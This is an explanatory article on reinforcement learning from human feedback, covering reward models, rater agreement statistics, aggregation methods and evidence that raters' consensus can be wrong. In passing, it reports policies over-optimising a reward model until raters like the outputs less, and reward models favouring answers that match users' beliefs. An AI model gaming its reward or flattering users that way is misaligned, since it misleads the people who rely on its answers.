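# Human rater agreement as a reward for AI systems, and what raters cannot check

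## How rater agreement becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on a reward that comes from people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula but people can recognise a good result, such as a clear explanation or a polite refusal. The people who judge are called raters, and they are usually paid contractors. The rater pool is the finite set of people whose judgments a developer collects for a task. Early work used RLHF to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, with a person choosing the better of two short clips. Researchers then applied the method to text, where it became a standard way to turn a language model, which has only learned to predict the next word, into an assistant.

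A system trained this way is rewarded for outputs that raters agree in approving. Approval mostly matches correctness when raters can check an answer, but when they can't, they may approve wrong answers or reject correct ones, and training still rewards whatever they approve.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The usual reference point is the pipeline behind InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First, they trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate example answers that raters had written for some 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends to the model). This produced a starting policy, which is the model that later training will reward.

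In the next step, raters ranked answers instead of writing them. Each ranking covered four to nine answers to one prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons from about 33,000 prompts. A reward model is a language model altered so that, instead of the next word, it outputs one number predicting how well raters would like an answer.

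Raters took no part in the last step. The policy wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards answers with higher scores. The policy therefore learns from predictions of human judgment, including predictions about answers that no human has read.

Developers ask raters to compare answers because, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Many interfaces also record how strong the preference is. An early one at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the developers reduced each rating to a plain choice before training. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, since the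 rater only preferred it to the others shown, and all of the answers may have been wrong.

The last step needs a brake. In earlier OpenAI work on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted from its starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single stock answer. It also keeps the policy's answers close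 to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the scores mean little elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies with progressively weaker penalties. Raters liked the summaries better at first, but liked them less with further optimisation. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that raters liked less.

### The Bradley–Terry model

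Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Solving for the gap gives

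r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P)),

the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks a.

Only the gap between two scores has meaning here. Adding 100 to both changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift their scores to make the raters' own example answers average zero. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) point out the drawback that a score of −14.5 can be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

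Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all comparisons. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer already has a much higher score. When the order is wrong it grows roughly in proportion to the mistaken gap.

Suppose ten raters compare two answers to a history question. One answer is fluent and gets the date wrong. The other is correct but clumsy. None of the raters has time to look the date up, and seven of the ten prefer the fluent one. Writing d for the score of the fluent answer minus the score of the correct one, the average loss is

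−0.7 · ln sigmoid(d) − 0.3 · ln sigmoid(−d).

The slope of the loss is sigmoid(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the falsehood. The loss there is 0.61. A reward model that scored the correct answer 0.85 higher would have a loss of 0.95, and training would move it towards preferring the falsehood. Adding raters does not help if the same share of them prefer the falsehood. If 700 out of 1,000 do, the result is still 0.85, with less random variation.

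The trained policy can then favour the false answer much more strongly than the raters did. For the penalised reward above, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). If the starting policy is equally likely to give either of the two history answers, then with β = 1 the optimum favours the false answer by 7 to 3, just as the raters did. With β = 0.1 the odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their final policies, which would give odds of about 23 million to 1 in this example. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and a real policy chooses among countless answers rather than two, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a 70–30 split among raters can lead the trained model to give the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

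### Ways of combining judgments

Consensus here means the single judgment produced by combining several raters' judgments, whether or not they were unanimous. The example above uses ten raters for convenience, but in practice most items get fewer than ten ratings. Developers differ in whether they combine judgments and at what stage.

Researchers often collect only one judgment per item. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each to save money, and Stiennon and colleagues usually did the same to cover more items. The judgments are then combined only in the reward model. If a thousand raters each see a different pair of the same general kind, and 70% of them choose the fluent answer, a reward model that cannot tell the raters apart fits the same 0.85 gap as before. This works to the extent that the model generalises across similar items rather than memorising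 individual choices.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how well such an implicit consensus matches what a population would prefer. They took a widely downloaded reward model and 150 pairs of answers, and asked three people to estimate how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 on prompts that allow several good answers. To improve the match, they asked a language model for ten simulated judgments per training pair and required the chosen answer's score to lead by a margin based on the split, from 0 (evenly divided) to 1 (unanimous). This raised the correlation to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers and left it at 0.80 for the others. The gain is modest, the test set is small, and the population's preferences were only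 guessed at by three people. Still, the result suggests that one choice per item is a poor record of how divided people are.

Majority voting needs several judgments of the same item. Stiennon and colleagues had these for part of their data, and taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. A vote also discards the size of the majority, so 7–3 and 10–0 splits yield the same training label. This exaggerates whatever lean the pool has. In the history example, a three-person panel drawn from a pool that leans 70–30 picks the false answer 78% of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 0.85 to about 1.29. A developer can avoid this by training on the share of votes instead of the winner.

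Developers can also give raters different weights based on their estimated skill. They can estimate skill from test items with known answers, or from how often a rater agrees with colleagues on shared items. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool to calibrate raters, and dismissed the lowest performers. Removing a rater is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero, and in their data, leaving out raters with poor agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. Keeping judgments that raters had marked as low-confidence also worked better than dropping them. A more basic problem is that skill estimates based on agreement can penalize raters for being right. In the history example, the three raters who preferred the correct answer would lose weight because they disagree with most of their colleagues.

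Wang and colleagues combine raters' reasons instead of their choices. They started from a public dataset in which up to three raters had each written a paragraph of feedback on an answer, and used a language model to extract short criteria from the paragraphs, each with a yes-or-no verdict (for instance, "accuracy of information: yes"). They kept a criterion only if every other rater of that answer had raised a closely similar one, as judged by a model that compares the meanings of phrases. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million extracted criteria passed. They made the filter strict because they preferred losing good criteria to training on one person's quirk. It therefore also discards anything that only one careful rater noticed, which on a hard question may be the error that matters. Medical evaluations use a related method, with criteria that physicians agree on.

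### Measuring agreement

The literature commonly uses two measures of rater agreement. Both measure reliability, which is how far raters agree with one another or with their own earlier judgments. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment, averaged over all pairs when there are more than two raters. On the history question, 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 53%. This is barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses, although the reward from those judgments clearly favors one side. Agreement across a whole dataset is usually higher, and was around 73% among Ouyang and colleagues' raters.

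The weakness of percentage agreement is that some of it is luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the formula, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned their answers at random while keeping their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

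Say two raters judge 100 items as "A" or "B", agree on 80 of them, and each says "A" 70 times. By chance both would say "A" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both "B" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so pₑ = 0.58. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. The same 80% can mean very different things depending on how lopsided the answers are:

| Each rater says "A" | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
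|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% of the time | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 90% of the time | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the bottom row, both raters said "A" on 80 items, each said "B" alone on 10, and they never agreed on a "B". If "B" stands for "contains an error", the raters have 80% agreement, but they never found the same error. Correcting for chance agreement is simpler when raters choose between two answers shown in random order, because chance agreement is then close to 50%. In that case, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings.

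Kappa corrects for agreement by luck but not for shared mistakes. Two raters who both accept every well-written false answer and reject every badly written true one have a kappa of 1. Accuracy, or how often judgments match the facts, has to be measured separately against ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the raters.

### Consensus as evidence and consensus as the standard

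Raters can share a mistake only on some kinds of question. Padmakumar and colleagues contrast asking for the capital of France with asking for the best season of the year. The capital is Paris whatever raters prefer, so their consensus is evidence of a fact, and that evidence can mislead. The best season is a matter of taste, and a rater pool can be wrong only about its own taste. In that case, the consensus or spread of opinion is what a developer wants to know, and it makes one answer better than another, so far as anything does.

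In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters may play. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. They can also exercise authority as a representative group whose decision binds because of who they are, like a jury or a legislature. Raters who extend the designers' judgment err when they depart from what the designers would have said. Coyne places the InstructGPT pipeline here, since its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. When raters supply evidence about a fact, their consensus can be wrong. When they exercise authority, or when the target is their own community's standard, it is much harder to say what being wrong would mean, beyond having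 asked an unrepresentative group.

For a factual matter such as a medication dose, Coyne would pick raters for expertise, check them against one another and treat disagreement as noise. A majority vote can then be defensible. For the offensiveness of a song lyric, he would pick raters who represent the community and preserve the split in their opinions. A low kappa is not a defect there, because people do differ about what is offensive, and throwing out raters who disagree with the majority would discard the information the developer set out to collect. Ouyang and colleagues raised a related concern about their own data. When a text mainly affects a minority group, the average rater's preference may be the wrong target, so they suggested giving more weight to raters from that group.

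It is not always easy to decide which role raters should have in a task. Coyne describes this as effectively a metaethical question, and people disagree about whether some values are matters of fact. The larger problem is that ordinary training data mixes tasks that call for different roles. Among InstructGPT's comparison prompts, 46% asked for generated text, such as a story, where taste matters a lot. Another 12% were open questions, many of which presumably had right and wrong answers. The instructions asked raters to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and Coyne observes that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view of the facts. He suspects that such instructions partly explain why agreement is often low.

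None of this is visible in the reward. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert explains that a reward model compresses honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the rater's culture and the interface they used. A reward gap of 0.85 has the same effect on the policy whether it comes from a warmer tone or a false date. Testing the finished policy on the same raters doesn't help either. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study that used contractors from Scale AI, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) warned that when the raters who supplied the training judgments also grade the result, a good grade shows only that the training fitted their judgments, not that those judgments capture what the developers care about. This matters little for the season question, but it is a serious problem for the date.

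### Human ratings, model graders and automatic checks

By 2025 and 2026, human raters were only one of several sources of reward. The most important addition is the automatic check, or verifiable reward. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, runs code against tests, or checks whether a required word appears the right number of times, and gives full reward or none. According to Wang and colleagues, recent general-purpose models with openly published weights are trained on both human feedback and verifiable rewards because the two fail in opposite ways. A reward model trained on human choices gives too much credit, for instance to long answers or answers that match the user's beliefs, while a program tends to give too little, for instance by rejecting "180 minutes" when the known answer is "3 hours". Automatic checks can also be used to make preference pairs. Lambert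 describes pairs in which the chosen answer is a correct solution and the rejected one is incorrect, so the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same but the preference comes from ground truth instead of raters.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the answers instead of a person. Coyne reports early findings that this does about as well as human rating on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. In the variant known as Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and the language model applies them to outputs. Human judgment still enters through the principles and the human-written text the model was trained on, but nobody has to look at the individual answers. In the NVIDIA method, raters write feedback, a language model extracts criteria from it, a rule discards the criteria that other raters did not share, and the resulting reward model judges new answers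 criterion by criterion.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also says that many teams new to the method skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Verifiable rewards are used mainly for problems whose answers a program can easily check, such as mathematics with a single answer and competitive programming. No program can easily check a long reply about a legal dispute or a historical controversy, so its reward still comes from raters or from a model used in their place.

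## How often raters agree, and whether agreement means accuracy

Developers want to know how good their raters' judgments are, and the easiest thing to measure is whether raters agree. In the early papers on training with human feedback, people agreed on which of two answers was better between 60% and 80% of the time. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, raters matched the researchers' choices about 77% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found about 73% agreement among their own raters and about 77% among a second group who supplied no training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported only about 63% agreement between their researchers and their raters. Corrected for chance, these rates correspond to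 kappas of roughly 0.26 to 0.54.

Many developers don't publish how often their raters agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

### What an agreement rate rules out

An agreement rate sets an upper limit on how accurate raters can be. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who answer a question differently cannot both be right. But experts who agree on every question may have got all, some or none of them right.

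The limits are easy to work out for questions with two options and one right answer. Say two raters agree on a share a of the questions, and a share c of their agreed answers is right. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy is

a·c + (1 − a)/2.

Counting agreements gives the developer a. It gives no information about c, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

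| Agreement (a) | Average accuracy if every agreed answer is wrong | Average accuracy if every agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 73% | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The range of possible accuracy widens as agreement rises. Corrada-Emmanuel gives 80% as the agreement rate in MT-Bench, a collection of more than 5,000 human judgments on pairs of chatbot answers. If those questions had right answers, the raters' average accuracy could be at most 90%, and it could be far lower with the same agreement rate. c is probably well above one half on most everyday questions, since people know a good deal about everyday matters, but testing this assumption requires answers from another source.

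### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters may also contradict their own earlier judgments. Survey researchers have worried about this since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

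Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same behaviour in two public datasets of human feedback. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies. In 20% of 683 pairs where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 raters score how harmful a request to an AI system would be, from 0 to 100. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The evidence on wording is thin because it comes from three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent.

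They then tested how removing inconsistent raters changes the consensus. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so they measured consistency indirectly. They divided the variance of each rater's scores on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected in a small random sample of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how the person rated. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

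That figure may combine two separate counts. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms scored above 50. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, votes from the consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts (about 11%), and votes from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts. If that is the source of the figure, dropping the inconsistent raters changed about one label in nine, which is still a lot for a choice that developers make routinely when they clean their data.

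It is also unclear whether the new labels were better. A rater who separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme will have widely spread scores, and under this ratio that spread counts as inconsistency, while a rater who marks every request about self-harm as 100 looks perfectly consistent. Nobody had an independent measure of how harmful the prompts were, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that the effect of such filtering on reward models is an open question. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not use those traits to screen out such raters in advance.

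### Three psychiatrists and an intraclass correlation

Consistency checks will not find raters who steadily apply a different standard from the one the developer intended. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Expertise does not remove the problem. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies that language models had written to invented mental-health messages. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

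For marks on a scale, exact agreement is too crude, since 4 and 5 are closer than 1 and 5. The researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in the marks that comes from real differences between the things being marked:

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(replies) is the variance that comes from some replies being better than others. V(raters) comes from some raters being stricter overall than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, such as raters ranking the replies differently. An ICC of 1 means that a mark depends only on the reply, and an ICC near 0 means that it depends almost entirely on who gave it and on chance. If one of two raters always marks exactly one point higher than the other, and each rater's marks have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.67, although the two never give the same mark.

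The psychiatrists' intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.087 for whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI system, meaning that less than 9% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the replies. ICCs for the other seven factors ranged from 0.161 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are considered poor under common guidelines. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

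The individual marks show how the 0.087 came about. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C said a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are defensible, and each psychiatrist applied theirs consistently.

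Averaging the marks of more raters would raise the reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliable an average is from the reliability of one rater, gives 0.22 for three psychiatrists, in line with what the researchers measured. It would take 32 to reach 0.75, which the guidelines call excellent. Another 32 psychiatrists of the same mix would then produce nearly the same average, but it would still be a compromise between people who want the disclaimer stated and people who don't. In Coyne's terms, these psychiatrists look more like a profession that has not settled its own standard than like witnesses to a fact.

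There were only three raters, and a different three might have produced quite different figures. The ICC also falls when the items are similar, because there is little real variation to detect. It may therefore be low partly because the four models wrote similar disclaimers, or none at all.

### Checking raters against reward models

Another approach is to compare raters' judgments with an outside standard. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, did this for Anthropic-HH, Bai and colleagues' widely used preference dataset. They took eight reward models that scored near the top of RewardBench, a public test of such models, and counted how many preferred the answer that the human rater had chosen. None did for 7% of the comparisons, and only one, two or three did for another 19%. Three or fewer models therefore agreed with the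 rater in just over a quarter of the data. The share was 39% for comparisons about harmlessness and 21% for those about helpfulness.

Some of these choices are plainly mistakes. When a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, the rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a dog bed and toys. The researchers had three new raters judge 160 of the comparisons, with the added options of marking both answers as good or both as bad. Agreement among these raters was fair to moderate, with kappas from just above 0.2 to above 0.4. Of the comparisons in which the new raters agreed with all eight models against the original choice, the researchers attributed 64% to simple mislabelling. In the harmlessness data, the new raters often marked both answers as bad, an option that was not available to the original raters or the reward models.

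A quarter is not an error rate, however, because the eight models also learned from preference data and can share raters' weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers. If a rater noticed an error that all eight models missed, Yeh and colleagues would have counted that rater's choice among the least reliable in the dataset. The comparison does measure how much the raters and the models disagree, and the follow-up with new raters makes it likely that many of the original labels were careless. Finding out how many of the remaining labels are false would require known answers.

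### A test with known answers

Many recent language models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and people tend to read this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in such a text led the model to write a later one, a question the researchers could settle by experiment.

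The researchers had two models with openly published weights, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, each solve 15 school-level arithmetic problems, which produced 30 reasoning texts. To test whether a later sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. They ran the models without randomness, so only the deletion could change the output. Another language model scored how close the old and new sentences were in meaning on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a score of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and set aside the rest. They checked 200 of these scores by hand and found them all correct.

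Each test question showed the text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Raters had to pick the one that changed the target when deleted, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. As a hint, they also saw how the model's new sentence began. The 80 raters were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They all answered the same 50 questions, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

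One question was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that stated the distance made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem. The target sentence depended instead on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

Raters were right 29% of the time on average, and the best reached 48%. Neither a science background nor familiarity with AI made a measurable difference, and raters who spent longer on a question did no better on it. They averaged 21% on the texts from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing and suggests that wrong options attracted them.

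On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the 80 raters chose the same answer. People guessing separately would almost never agree that much, so the raters evidently shared ideas about how such texts work. The answer they agreed on was right on 10 of those 25 questions, or 40%. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Random guessing would get about six right on average, and ten or more about 7% of the time. With so few questions, the consensus was not clearly better than chance.

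Levy and colleagues also took the most popular answer to each of the 50 questions, however small its lead, and these answers were also right 40% of the time. The vote therefore did better than the average individual. But it was no more accurate on the 25 questions with strong agreement than on the other 25, so a developer who kept only the high-agreement items, as many do to clean their data, would not have ended up with more accurate answers. The share of agreed answers that are right, which is c in the formula for two raters, was about 0.4 for the whole pool here and did not rise with agreement.

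The result applies to an unusual kind of question, because the ground truth covers only what happens when one sentence is deleted. If two sentences carry the same information, deleting either one may not affect the model, even though deleting both would. Raters also had no practice or feedback, and ordinary life doesn't prepare people to predict how a deletion will affect a language model, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate how accurate raters are in general. It is an example of raters agreeing strongly on a question they had no good way to check, even though they understood the subject matter and could all have done the arithmetic.

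### Higher agreement without higher accuracy

Developers can raise agreement by writing clearer instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. The researchers, three doctoral students, gave identical instructions to 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and themselves. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the texts that divided the students tended to divide the models too. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the students and between students and models.

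That is good evidence that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and vague rules rather than careless people, but it does not show that the agreed labels were correct. Nakamura and colleagues note that when a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings, and comparing their labels cannot separate these cases. They also describe a tension between reliability and validity, which is whether a measure captures the intended concept. A rule such as counting how often a keyword appears will produce nearly perfect agreement but may miss the concept altogether. Similarly, if a developer collecting training data told raters always to prefer the longer answer, agreement would approach 100%, but the reward would have little to do with which answer was true.

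### Rater equivalence

Agreement is still a useful standard when there is no fact to compare with. Researchers usually test a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as harmful and harmless, against the majority vote of a small panel. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue that this is often unjustified where there is no definitive truth and people legitimately differ. They recommend scoring the classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. They also propose a benchmark called rater equivalence, the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgment does as well as the classifier.

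Suppose that on every item 70% of a large pool give one verdict and 30% give the other, and that the majority verdict varies from item to item. A prediction's score is how often it matches another rater drawn at random. One rater's verdict matches another's 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A majority vote of three raters matches 61% of the time, and a vote of five matches 63%. A fourth rater adds nothing if a coin toss settles ties. A vote of the whole pool matches only 70% of the time, because 30% of raters disagree with it. If a classifier matches 62% of the time, five is the smallest number of raters whose vote does at least as well, so its rater equivalence is five. Rater equivalence is easier to interpret than the 62% alone, which looks poor to a reader who doesn't know that the maximum is 70%.

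Like the other measures of agreement, rater equivalence rewards a classifier for matching people. Suppose the same items have right answers, and the majority is wrong on one item in five. A classifier that always gives the right answer will match a random rater on 70% of the items where the majority is right and on 30% of the rest, or 62% overall, which gives it a rater equivalence of five. A classifier that copies the majority, errors included, will match 70% of the time. No finite panel can do as well, so this classifier scores higher on rater equivalence than the one that is always right.

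Measuring raters' accuracy requires independent answers. Levy and colleagues got theirs by running the models again. A calculation or a reference work is enough for a sum or a date, but answers to medical questions usually come from a panel of experts, who also make mistakes. Developers can test raters this way only on questions that somebody was able to answer. If they use the score as a guide to the rest of the data, they assume that raters do equally well on questions for which nobody has an answer, where raters are most likely to do worse.

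## When pooling raters recovers the truth

Developers without an answer key can ask several raters the same question and combine their judgments, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have studied when this works. It depends on how often each rater is right and whether raters tend to be wrong about the same things.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

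The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first result in 1785, on majority votes about a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that voters err independently, so knowing whether one is right gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows, and it approaches certainty.

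Take p = 0.6 and three raters. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for other groups gives:

| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
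| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

If raters are each right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, their majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. In a pool of 101, about 60 people will choose the same answer whether each rater is right 40% or 60% of the time, so only someone who already knows the answer can tell whether the majority is right.

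Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can be correlated even when voters never speak to one another, because the same causes affect them all. Voters may see the same misleading evidence, share concepts and methods, or work in the same noisy room. Raters read the same instructions and the same fluent answer, and many learned the same popular misconceptions.

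One repair is to group questions by circumstances and assume independence only within each group. But the other assumption, that people are right more often than not, is then harder to defend. It may hold over all questions, but it probably fails among questions with misleading evidence. Say three quarters of the questions are straightforward, and each rater gets 70% of these right. The rest are misleading, and each rater gets 30% of them right. The average rater is right 60% of the time, as in the middle column of the table. A majority vote of three raters is right on 64.2% of questions, and a vote of five on 66.8%. Adding more raters never raises this above 75%, because a very large pool gets almost every straightforward question right and almost every misleading one wrong.

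For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends giving up the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. It favours the weaker assumption that voters are competent in more circumstances than they are incompetent, and the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

### Errors that raters share

For raters who give numerical scores, there is a simple formula for how much a shared tendency to err reduces the value of a large pool. Let each rater's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

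σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

while the average of m independent scores has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

So n correlated raters are worth m independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Raters hired | Worth, if r = 0.05 | Worth, if r = 0.2 | Worth, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
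| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.2 caps any pool at the equivalent of five independent raters, so hiring a hundred people instead of ten adds the equivalent of little more than one. Here r is the correlation between raters' errors, so raters who agree because they are all right don't raise it. The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes, but the benefit of adding raters levels off there too. In the pool with misleading questions, the correlation between whether any two raters are right is 0.125, which gives a cap of eight.

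The formula also covers only error that varies from rater to rater. If every rater overestimates by ten points, so does the average. A popular statistical explanation of the wisdom of crowds rules this out by assuming that individual estimates scatter evenly around the truth. The standard example is a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the crowd's estimate was less than 1% too high. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested the assumption and found that it predicts a much larger advantage for the crowd than the data show. The crowd beat most of its members in fewer than 70% of the experiments, so a person picked at random had a fair chance of doing better than the crowd.

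### Estimating skill without an answer key

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, warn against majority votes on items so complex that most raters get them wrong and only a minority are experts. They suggest giving the more reliable raters more weight on such items. Low agreement is common even in medicine, where they cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer.

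The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. It requires several raters to have judged many of the same items, and it alternates between guessing the answers and grading the raters:

1. Give every item a provisional answer, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional answers as correct and work out each rater's error rates. The rates are separate for each kind of mistake, since a rater may miss many real errors but seldom raise a false alarm.
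3. Use these error rates, and how common each answer is overall, to calculate a new probability for every answer to every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

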